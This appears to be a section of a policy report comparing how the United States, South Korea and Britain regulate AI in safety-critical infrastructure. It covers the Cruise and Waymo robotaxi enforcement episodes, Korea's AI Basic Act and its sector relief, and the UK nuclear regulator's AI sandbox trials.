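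A deployment permit alone does not allow a company to run a robotaxi service. When the California DMV (2021) gave permits to Waymo and Cruise, it noted that commercial passenger service also needed the CPUC's authorisation. The CPUC looks at matters such as how a company protects its riders, and it relies on the DMV to judge the driving.

Cities have much less power, although their staff often see problems first. In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city objected, and its fire department had recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in the way of its crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet, which the city had no power to limit.

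### When software is the driver

The United States has traditionally divided road safety between the federal government, which regulates vehicles, and the states, which license drivers. This works when the driver is a person. If someone drives past a row of cones into a construction site, the police can ticket the driver and the state can suspend the driver's licence, with no need to recall the car.

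A mistake by self-driving software is both a driving error and a vehicle defect, so NHTSA can treat it as a reason for a recall and the DMV can treat it as evidence that the company should lose its permit. NHTSA recognised this overlap in 2016, when it told Google that it would treat the self-driving system as the "driver" under some vehicle standards.

Driver licensing also depends on judging people one at a time. California can suspend the licence of a person who collects four penalty points in a year. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times between April and November 2026, which would be a very bad record for one person. But the fleet drives as far as thousands of people do, so a fixed limit on violations makes little sense. A regulator needs to know the rate at which the software makes this mistake, per mile or per construction zone. It also has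 to consider that the cars share software, so a fault in one car is probably present in thousands of others.

An officer who stopped an empty car had no driver to ticket, but the DMV's 2026 rules let police cite the company instead, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. The safety researcher Phil Koopman told ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, though a record of violations might influence it. The citations could be more useful as data for the DMV than as punishment.

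### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

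Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, briefed several authorities the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to review its conduct, found that senior staff already knew about the dragging. Cruise staff played video of the crash in the briefings but did not mention the dragging aloud, and connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings. The DMV said it saw the video only up to the car's first stop.

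| Authority | What Cruise told it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Briefing on 3 October and a written report that omitted the dragging | Opened an investigation in mid-October and fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 |
| DMV | Briefing on 3 October; full video on 13 October, by the DMV's account | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October |
| CPUC | Phone call on 3 October that omitted the dragging; full video on 19 October | Suspended passenger service on 24 October and approved a $112,500 penalty in June 2024 |

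Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspensions, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds to a collision. A year later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay another $500,000.

Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the three fines, which totaled about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

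All the regulators initially depended on Cruise for evidence, because there was no driver to interview and the recordings belonged to the company. Their reviews could therefore all fail for the same reason. Having several regulators still helped. The DMV said in its suspension order that it learned of the dragging from another government agency and then asked Cruise for the rest of the video. If Cruise had briefed only the DMV, the DMV might have taken longer to find out.

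A stronger rule on evidence could have achieved the same result with one regulator. If California had required Cruise to hand over the complete recording within a day, the DMV would not have needed a tip. The DMV also took 11 days to suspend the permits after receiving the full video, so Cruise's omission accounts for only half of the 22 days between the crash and the suspension.

### Waymo's freeway ban in November 2026

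In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix, Arizona, drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving and added measures to help the cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own chronology, attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

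Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 12 June it reported a recall of 3,871 vehicles to NHTSA. It began installing new software four days later and returned to freeways on 25 June, before all the cars had the update.

Despite the fix, Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

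| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November | Three cars enter the closure on Route 101 |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass the highway patrol on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways |
| 17 November | The restriction becomes public, and Waymo says it has paused freeway service elsewhere |
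| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls with NHTSA |

The DMV concluded that Waymo's freeway service was "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The agency restricted both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so Waymo could not continue the same freeway trips as tests. The cars could still use ordinary streets.

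In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman said the new incidents occurred after restrictions and corrective actions taken since 18 May. In effect, the DMV was judging whether the federal recall repair had worked. This is the clearest case of one authority catching a problem that another's process had missed. NHTSA does not normally test a company's software fix before the cars return to the road.

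The DMV probably also stopped the cars sooner than Waymo would have. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving one day after the Bay Area incidents, but in November its cars were still entering closed lanes four days after the Route 101 incident. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and called the episodes largely isolated, as quoted in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

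California's order applied only within the state. Waymo also offered freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), and it paused those voluntarily. If the pause began only when Waymo announced it, the company's cars kept using freeways in three other states for six days after California had found an imminent hazard. Of these regulators, only NHTSA had nationwide power, but the federal recall came two days after the announcement.

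#### What the recalls added

One of Waymo's two November recalls covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final repair by the end of the month, so its remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall covers intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished the update for the second recall on 6 November, 13 days before filing it.

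A traditional recall gets owners to bring in their cars for repair. Waymo owns its fleet and can update the software itself, so these recalls mainly create a public record of the defect and the remedy. That record is still valuable because the June report lets outsiders see that the Phoenix failures came first and that Waymo's early measures did not prevent the later failures in California.

NHTSA can also investigate whether a recall worked, but it does so slowly. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall because its cars sometimes drove on before a stopped school bus had turned off its flashing lights. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall update was adequate. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. By comparison, the DMV responded to the failed construction-zone fix within six weeks of the first October incident.

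### What the crash data show

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these episodes suggest. Waymo compares the crashes its cars have without a human driver, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The analysis covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in five metropolitan areas, with 55% of the distance in California. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark, or 841 fewer, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

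These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, or roughly 0.7 per million miles, compared with about 1,026, or roughly 3.8 per million miles, for human drivers. Waymo publishes a list of its crashes with the matching NHTSA report numbers, so outsiders can check the count.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar result. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), the study covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco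 result might reflect inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable.

The two studies make it hard to argue that Waymo's cars are generally more dangerous than human drivers, but they are much weaker evidence about freeways. An earlier version of Waymo's data page, from March 2026, said its human benchmarks were for surface streets. The freeway closures also caused no collisions, so they would not appear in the crash figures, which don't count a car driving between construction workers if it hits no one. The data also show little about deaths, because average US drivers would have caused only about three over this distance.

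Human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A system as safe as a human driver therefore has about an 83% chance of completing California's required 50,000 test miles without an injury crash. A system five times as dangerous still has about a 39% chance. The distance requirement may expose a very bad system, but the DMV has to rely mainly on the safety case to tell a good system from a mediocre one. To do that, it needs staff who can find the weak points in a company's argument.

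### Federal capacity and plans to move authority

NHTSA is responsible for these systems nationwide but has few specialists. According to news reports in February 2025, its Office of Automation Safety had about seven people before federal job cuts removed roughly three. That count is almost two years old, and other NHTSA engineers work on defects, so it is only a rough measure of what the agency can do now. IIHS concluded in July 2026 that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. Its researchers could obtain mileage only for Waymo, so they could not calculate crash rates for other companies.

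Congress has considered giving the federal government more responsibility for regulating driverless cars. In January 2026 a House subcommittee discussed a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require developers to prepare a safety case and limit the states' power to regulate how automated driving systems perform. The House passed an earlier bill of the same name in 2017, but the Senate did not. California still had its permit powers in November 2026, as its order against Waymo shows.

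Supporters of a national rule reasonably argue that a driving system has the same faults in every state, so a fault found in Phoenix should lead to precautions in San Francisco. A federal permit could provide that. But a law that removed state permits and left NHTSA with only its existing recall process would take away the power that stopped both Cruise and Waymo. NHTSA normally has to investigate before it can order a recall, so it would need a faster way to suspend a service and enough staff to decide when to use it.

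In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to adapt its standards on gear selectors, windscreen wipers and lights to vehicles without manual controls. The changes would make it easier to sell such vehicles but would not settle who decides whether the software drives well enough.

### Whether several regulators helped

The division of authority improved safety in both episodes, mainly because the DMV could act without waiting for anyone else. Only its permit power took cars off the road quickly. The CPUC's suspension of Cruise added little, since the company could not carry passengers in driverless cars without the DMV's permits.

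Some evidence suggests that divided authority delays new services. The DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, but Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to start service in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. On 14 August 2026, the CPUC approved an updated passenger safety plan for an expanded area and a new vehicle (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Waymo had planned to start in San Diego in mid-2026, so the second approval probably delayed it by a couple of months at most, and Waymo's own preparations may account for some of that time.

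Responses to danger were delayed because Cruise withheld information, Waymo's June repair failed, and the DMV took days to act on what it knew. Merging the DMV's and CPUC's powers would not have fixed any of these problems. The DMV could have acted earlier in both cases with automatic access to the companies' recordings and a rule requiring them to report every time a car entered a closed lane, even if it hit nothing.

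## South Korea's AI law and its sector ministries

Unlike the United States, South Korea has a general AI law with binding duties for AI in infrastructure. The law, usually called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026 with an enforcement decree that contains the detailed rules. The Act itself names energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport. For some of these uses, the decree lets companies meet the Act's main duties by complying with their industry's safety law.

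The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) explains that AI policy went to the part of the ministry that regulates telecoms companies. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, thinks the ministry chose a general law partly to gain authority over a technology that many agencies wanted to regulate. He writes as a participant, having advised the ministry against this approach in 2021 and later helped draft proposals to change the law.

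### Which systems are high-impact

Of the Act's duties that depend on how a system is used, the strictest apply to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and its use is listed in Article 2. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, lists ten areas and includes a power to add more by decree. Four of the ten cover energy, water, nuclear facilities and transport.

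In January 2026 the ministry published a guideline that narrows the list considerably. The table compares the Act with Park's summary of the guideline and the decree.

| Area | Uses listed in the Act | Uses the guideline covers | Can compliance with sector law count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Energy supply | Fully automated electricity supply | Not listed in the decree |
| Water | Production of drinking water | Fully automated drinking water supply | Not listed in the decree |
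| Nuclear | Safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities | Certain nuclear facilities | Yes |
| Transport | Main operation and management of vehicles, facilities and systems | Highly automated cars, self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, and some traffic systems | Yes, for self-driving cars and self-navigating ships |

Software that recommends chlorine doses at a waterworks, for example, is in a listed area, but under the guideline it would probably not be high-impact if staff make the decision. The ministry said in January that few systems currently qualify as high-impact apart from cars that can drive without a person ready to take over. The infrastructure rules are therefore mostly meant for future systems.

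The guideline does not bind the courts. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's commentary on the drafts, notes that judges would ultimately settle disputes over what counts as high-impact. A judge could apply the Act's broader wording and classify the waterworks software as high-impact.

### What suppliers have to do

Article 34 gives suppliers of high-impact AI five main duties:

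- run a risk management plan
- explain the system's results, its main criteria and its training data, as far as technically feasible
- run a plan to protect users
- have people manage and supervise the system
- keep documents showing what they did

Under the ministry's guideline on these duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, human supervision includes ways of detecting errors, a kill switch, regular checks and staff training. The guideline also contains a form for the safety documents and a worked example, but the example is about recruitment, so it will not help the supplier of a pump controller much. Park points out that a rejected job applicant needs an explanation of the criteria, while someone checking a safety system needs the test methods and incident logs.

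The duties apply to companies that develop AI and provide it to others, or that provide products and services based on it. The ministry decided that an organisation using AI in its own business is normally a "user". Under this interpretation, the law protects a nuclear plant operator as a user, but most of the duties do not protect people who live near the plant.

Park considers this backwards, and he is right about nuclear plants. A plant operator can demand tests and compensation in its contract with the supplier, but people living near the plant have no such contract. The guideline recommends considering other affected people in some cases, though Park finds no clear basis for that recommendation in the Act.

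The ministry's interpretation also seems to exclude AI that a company builds for itself. A water company that trained its own controller and never provided it to anyone else would probably have no duties under Article 34, even though the same controller from an outside supplier could be high-impact. Park thinks a court could reject the interpretation, because the Act's phrase "AI use business operator" fits a water company better than a software reseller.

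### When sector law is enough

Under Article 34(3), a company that has taken equivalent measures specified in the decree is treated as having met the five duties. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) said it had consulted other agencies on the draft decree, including the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, which regulates nuclear plants, and the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy. According to Park, the final decree gives relief from some or all of the duties for nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars, self-navigating ships and digital medical products.

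Electricity and drinking water are not in these groups. The supplier of a fully automated grid controller therefore has to meet the AI Act's duties directly, whatever electricity law requires. The relief covers only Article 34, so a nuclear supplier still has to work out whether its system is high-impact and tell its customer that the product uses AI.

It is unclear how closely the two sets of duties must match. Article 34(3) requires equivalent measures, which suggests that a supplier would still have to explain its training data if nuclear law has no such requirement. The ministry stated more broadly that companies would meet their duties under the AI law by fulfilling those under the relevant sector laws.

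This matters because nuclear rules may not cover the same subjects. Han, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *International Regulatory Frameworks for AI in Nuclear Power Plants*, say that AI models conflict with existing regulatory frameworks, which suit software that does not change. If that is true of Korean nuclear law, a supplier could comply fully without showing that its training data included rare accidents. The nuclear regulator could use a revision of its technical standards to add such requirements. It received a plan to reorganise those standards in March 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nuclear Safety Regulatory Technical Standards, Over 10,000 Pages, to Be Revised* (2026).

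Korea leaves its sector laws unchanged and accepts compliance with them under its AI law, whereas the EU is rewriting its machinery law to include the AI requirements. Korean companies got relief on the first day because they didn't have to wait for new sector rules, but this relief adds nothing to nuclear law. Korea's method is better where sector rules already cover AI, but riskier where regulators wrote the rules for older technology.

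### An AI adviser in a reactor control room

Suppose a company sells software that reads alarms during a disturbance at a nuclear plant and recommends an emergency procedure. The operators make the final decision.

| Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the system is high-impact | The supplier |
| Confirm the answer if the supplier asks | The Minister of Science and ICT |
| Check the five main duties | The nuclear regulator, as far as compliance with nuclear law counts; otherwise the science ministry |
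| Tell the plant operator that the product uses AI | The supplier, which the science ministry can fine |
| Assess effects on people's basic rights | The supplier, with no penalty if it does not |
| Oversee use of the software at the plant | The nuclear regulator |
| Investigate after a failure | The nuclear regulator for the plant, and the science ministry for any remaining duties of the supplier |

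Han and colleagues argue that the Act classifies systems mainly by industry, so even simple monitoring software at a nuclear plant could be high-impact. Park finds that the ministry's guideline largely excludes AI that is not fully autonomous. The control-room software may or may not count as high-impact, since the Act covers nuclear operation broadly but a person approves each action.

The operators' presence is a fairly weak reason to exclude the advisory software. In an emergency, they may have only minutes to act and could follow a wrong recommendation because they have no time to check it. Han and colleagues propose grading nuclear AI by both its autonomy and its importance to safety. The software could then face strict requirements even though it only gives advice, while a tool that schedules painting would face hardly any.

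A supplier that is unsure can ask the science minister to confirm the classification, and the minister may set up an expert committee for advice. Article 33 does not require the minister to consult the nuclear regulator, and it leaves the remaining procedure to the decree. If the minister decided without the regulator, the agency that knows the reactor best would have no part in judging how much the reactor depends on the software.

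Once the system is high-impact, the nuclear relief should remove most of the duplication. Han and colleagues warn that plant operators may face overlapping rules, but they give no example and do not discuss the relief. A bigger problem is that nuclear law places its main duties on the plant operator, while the AI law places its duties on the supplier. If the operator has complied with nuclear law, the supplier might claim the relief without having done equivalent work itself.

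The remaining duties would add little. The supplier can state in a contract or manual that the product uses AI, which the plant operator would know anyway. The supplier must also make an effort to assess the product's effects on basic rights. Public institutions must give priority to products that have had this assessment, so doing one could help the supplier sell to Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-owned company that runs the country's reactors.

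After a failure, the science ministry could order the supplier to correct or suspend any violation. It would need the nuclear regulator's advice first, because withdrawing software that operators rely on could create a new risk. If Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power had built the software for its own use, the supplier's duties would probably not apply, and the nuclear regulator would be the only safety authority involved.

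### The first ten months

Most of the evidence about the Act so far concerns rules and guidance, with little on enforcement. The ministry issued five guidelines in late January, according to Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026). Two cover high-impact AI, and the others cover transparency, the safety of very large models and impact assessments. The high-impact guidelines came out on the day the law took effect, so suppliers had no time to prepare using the final versions.

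The ministry had rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). For at least the first year, it is not imposing fines and will investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. A lack of fines in 2026 therefore can't be used to judge whether companies are complying.

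The procedure for confirming high-impact AI was one of the five subjects that drew the most comments on the draft decree, according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025). It is unclear how many suppliers have since used the procedure, or whether the science ministry and the nuclear regulator have disagreed about a system.

Even after the grace period, the maximum fine will be 30 million won (about $20,000), which would hardly matter to a company that supplies reactors. The power to order a company to suspend a violation could matter much more. DLA Piper's legal guide, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, explains that the ministry can investigate when it learns of a possible violation or receives a complaint. This makes complaints important, but a plant's neighbours may not know that its control room uses AI, because the law requires suppliers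 to inform only the plant operator.

### Coordination between ministries

The best-documented overlap so far is in telecoms. Two days before the AI Basic Act took effect, the Korea Media and Communications Commission published a guideline stating that telecoms law applies broadly to AI services. The commission's predecessor had also interpreted that law broadly when it sanctioned Facebook for rerouting Korean users' connections in a way that slowed the service, but the Supreme Court cancelled those sanctions in 2023. DLA Piper expects agencies to keep handling AI problems in their own fields, with the science ministry coordinating overall.

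The government has two bodies above the ministries. The President chairs the first, the National AI Strategy Committee, which includes ministers and outside experts. The second is a council of chief AI officers, who are vice-ministers from each ministry. The council discussed the national AI action plan before the committee published the final version in February 2026, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). Ministries can settle disagreements in these bodies, but there is little evidence yet of how they would handle a dispute over a reactor or a power grid.

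The action plan is unusually critical of a law that had only just taken effect. As Park reports, it warns that ministries are pursuing separate AI bills that could conflict with or duplicate existing law. It tells the science ministry to find better ways to remove overlapping rules, divide duties more clearly between developers, distributors and organisations that use AI, and protect affected people instead of users. If lawmakers adopt the last change, suppliers will have to consider people who live near a nuclear plant.

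This part of the plan shows that the government's own advisers accepted much of Park's criticism, but it is not independent support because Park helped to shape it. The science ministry has formed a task force to amend the Act, but the July 2026 amendment to the decree dealt with other subjects. The draft amendment covered public purchasing and groups that have difficulty using AI, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

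Korea's experience partly fits Marisam's finding that agencies tend to avoid duplicating each other's work. The science ministry consulted the nuclear regulator and gave up some of its role in nuclear AI before the law took effect. The ministry has been slower to deal with the people and systems that the law leaves out, although the action plan addresses some of them.

Park would go further and have the science ministry set only general guidelines, while other agencies amend their own laws. The nuclear regulator could then decide what evidence a control-room system needs. This approach would also depend on coordination between ministries, which Park considers relatively weak in Korea.

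## Britain leaves AI to its existing regulators

Britain has no general AI law, so a company that uses AI in a reactor, a power network or an aircraft answers to its existing safety regulators. Much of the evidence on how this works comes from the nuclear sector. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has run two trials of AI with industry, and in 2025 a government taskforce examined what happens when several authorities oversee the same site.

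### From the 2023 white paper to late 2026

In March 2023 the Conservative government set out this arrangement in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It listed five principles for regulators to apply with their existing powers: safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Ministers chose not to make the principles legally binding at first. They also promised a central function to monitor risks across sectors and help regulators act consistently.

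Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it has not introduced an AI bill. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law. In its reply on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that common international principles should come first. He wants the G20 countries to agree on safeguards in November 2027, and the government has no timetable for a British AI law.

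*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that ministers accept existing rules may not always be enough. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The clause concerns AI companies, so it would probably have little effect on a power station that trains a controller on its own data.

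### Money and expertise from the centre

In February 2024 the government set aside £10 million to help regulators prepare for AI. Three months later the House of Commons science committee called this clearly insufficient. The government's Regulatory Innovation Office has since offered regulators a total of up to £3.6 million through a newer fund. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) received £261,028, about 7% of that, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation*.

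ONR paid for both its AI trials with grants it won in government competitions. *Regulatory sandboxing* (ONR, 2026) acknowledges that competitions may not provide money when the industry needs a trial, and ONR is considering asking companies to pay instead.

Companies already cover about 95% of ONR's costs, according to the taskforce's final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025). But ONR can charge them for research and staff training only if the work relates directly to technology it already regulates. This makes it hard for ONR to build expertise in AI before a company proposes to use AI. Grants help, but a regulator can't easily hire permanent specialists with money that runs out after seven months.

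Central government has more expertise at its AI Security Institute, which employs over a hundred technical experts by Narayan's count. They mainly study the most advanced general-purpose models, but they could also help ONR test a neural network.

The Commons committee assessed the size of the budget but not its results. ONR plans to review its latest trial with its partners in early 2027. That review should show whether any of the companies has made progress with its AI system.

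### What an operator must show before AI affects safety

British safety law mostly sets goals and leaves companies to decide how to meet them. Operators of nuclear sites, railways and electricity networks must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". Aviation rules are more detailed.

| Regulator | What the company must show | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| ONR | A safety case showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable | ONR reviews the most important changes |
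| Ofgem (energy), with the Health and Safety Executive | Network equipment prevents danger as far as reasonably practicable | Usually none for control software |
| Civil Aviation Authority | The system works as intended, and dangerous failures are sufficiently unlikely | The authority certifies the design |
| Office of Rail and Road | Risks are as low as reasonably practicable | An independent assessor examines significant changes |

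None of these tests mentions training data, so the regulator or assessor has to decide what evidence an AI system needs. Ofgem's 2025 guidance on the ethical use of AI covers governance, risk and staff skills but creates no new legal duties. The Civil Aviation Authority's 2024 strategy adapts the white paper's principles to aviation, but certification remains the binding test.

The grid is therefore the easiest place for an AI system to enter service without a regulator examining it. A network company could start using a learned voltage controller after its own checks, and regulators might examine it only after an incident. An airline, by contrast, can't carry passengers in an aircraft with a learned flight controller until the aviation authority has certified it.

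The phrase "reasonably practicable" also affects how much protection a company must put around an AI system. Under some court rulings, a company may leave out a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. According to Fingleton, to justify leaving out a measure in the nuclear industry, the cost must be about ten times the benefit when the risk is near the highest level ONR normally accepts, but only has to match the benefit when the risk is already very low.

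For example, a nuclear plant might consider a separate system that stops a pump if the AI controller operates it incorrectly. If that system would prevent £2 million of expected harm, a plant near the upper limit would have to install it unless it cost more than £20 million. For a plant with very low risk, the threshold would be £2 million.

The taskforce wanted to replace this test with ordinary proportionality, which could bring the threshold closer to £2 million for every plant. The government plans to define the test in legislation. With an AI controller, though, the expected harm is harder to determine than the multiplier, because it depends on how often the controller will fail.

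### The first ONR trial: plant defects and a robot

ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive discharges and waste in England, ran their first AI trial in 2023. They used a regulatory sandbox, the kind of joint exercise that the US nuclear industry has asked for. Their report, *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, describes two systems. One would use plant data to predict defects in important structures. The other would control a robot in a glovebox, a sealed container for handling radioactive material.

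Contributors included EDF Energy, Rolls-Royce, Sellafield and several universities. Adelard, a safety consultancy, drafted a mock safety case, and the participants looked for its weak points. The case had to show that the requirements were complete and that the system met them at the outset and would continue to do so.

The robot was the closest either trial came to an autonomous control system. Participants asked whether its arms could push hard enough to break the glovebox and whether it could reshape nuclear material in a way that might start a chain reaction. They considered introducing it in phases. The AI would first learn from an operator, then work under supervision, and finally act alone within limits set by equipment that does not use AI.

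The regulators concluded that companies would struggle to prove an AI system's reliability. They also advised companies to assume that existing training data is inadequate when a system is moved to a new task. For example, a robot that has learned to handle one type of container would need new evidence before it handled another.

### The second ONR trial: welds and waste

The second trial ran from September 2025 to March 2026. The Health and Safety Executive and the defence nuclear regulator joined, and the University of York contributed a method for checking machine learning in vehicles.

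Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station put forward AI that examines X-ray images of welds. It would either clear each weld or flag it as having unacceptable defects. A radiographer would review every flagged weld but only a sample of the cleared ones.

The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90% of serious defects with 95% confidence. A developer could demonstrate this by testing the system on 29 defective welds, provided it misses none. Even that may be difficult, because good manufacturing produces few defective welds to test.

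A system that just met the target would clear 10 out of every 100 seriously defective welds. If the radiographer rechecked a random 5% of the cleared images, they would see only one in 20 of those missed defects. The sampling would help show whether the system was getting worse, but it would be a weak safeguard for any particular weld.

The developers also trained and tested the models only on images of defects, so their tests can't show how often the system would reject a good weld.

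Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which decommission old nuclear sites, brought systems for handling waste. One would monitor drops of radioactive sludge to estimate how runny it is, then advise an operator how far to fill a container. Another would identify particular waste items on camera. It finds about 80% of them so far, whereas the existing manual process puts no waste in the wrong category. A separate radiation detector would check the items the AI identifies. If it checked only those, it would catch false alarms but not items the AI missed.

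ONR found no fundamental reason why these ideas would conflict with existing regulation. It said this finding was not a formal regulatory position and that a separate team would judge any real application, which helps keep its decisions independent.

The finding is also narrow, because the models in this trial do a single task, stop learning before anyone uses them, and don't directly control a reactor. Separate research for ONR in April 2026 found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences, though combining such AI with conventional technology could make many uses possible. Much like the US regulator, ONR therefore has adequate legal powers but no settled method of judging the most important systems.

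### The taskforce on overlapping regulators

In 2025 the government asked the economist John Fingleton and four other experts to find ways to deliver nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without reducing safety. They took written evidence twice, held workshops and visited sites. Their report does not link evidence to particular respondents, so readers can't check how many complaints came from companies that would save money. The review was not about AI and mostly mentions it as a useful tool for safety experts.

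Fingleton's clearest example of duplication is the removal of asbestos from an old reactor at Winfrith in Dorset. After four years of work, the approved plan was withdrawn because of a change of regulators. The site operator had to get its own asbestos licence, although its contractor already had one. This duplicated records without changing how anyone did the work. It caused a 12-month delay and cost about £8.5 million.

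At some defence sites, companies must follow the rules of both ONR and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, often for the same equipment. A single defence project can involve up to six regulators.

Several of the review's other examples have little to do with overlap, including two problems that merging authorities would not have prevented. When Hitachi-GE sought approval for a reactor design, some ONR inspectors objected to how high it would lift spent fuel. One alternative they raised needed a ramp structure 230 metres long, and ONR eventually accepted the original design. In the other case, a company decided against building in modules because it thought the regulator would object, but the regulator said nobody had asked it.

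#### A lead decision-maker

The taskforce proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, with five full-time members, to settle disputes between regulators and make the final decision on major safety, environmental and planning questions. ONR would lead in the meantime. The taskforce also wanted to merge the defence regulator into ONR and, as far as possible, to have one regulator for each type of hazard.

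The Chief Nuclear Inspector, who runs ONR, would normally chair the Commission. This is a problem if ONR disagrees with the Environment Agency. The proposal lets a deputy preside in cases of conflict, but the deputy would also be a nuclear inspector.

The report records objections to moving control of radioactive substances from the Environment Agency to ONR: overlap in this area caused fewer problems, a transfer would disrupt the agency, and its pollution and habitat staff would become less familiar with nuclear sites. The taskforce settled for giving ONR the same powers as the agency, so the two could agree who leads at each site. This could reduce duplication, although it would technically increase overlap.

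Defenders of ONR's very low targets for radiation doses told the taskforce that inspectors use them only to decide when to stop pressing for improvements. Fingleton replied that companies treat the targets as requirements.

Wildlife protection is also in dispute. Three planned fish protections at Hinkley Point C would cost more than $926 million, according to *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development* (Carbonez, 2026). One of them, a network of underwater speakers, would save less than one salmon and between about 100 and 528 twaite shad a year. The taskforce wants to let developers pay into a nature fund instead, but local ecosystems might suffer.

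#### What the government has done

The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026. It promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to implement them by the end of 2027 if Parliament's timetable allows. ONR became the single point of contact for significant projects that involve several regulators. By September it was leading a group of six regulatory bodies, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026).

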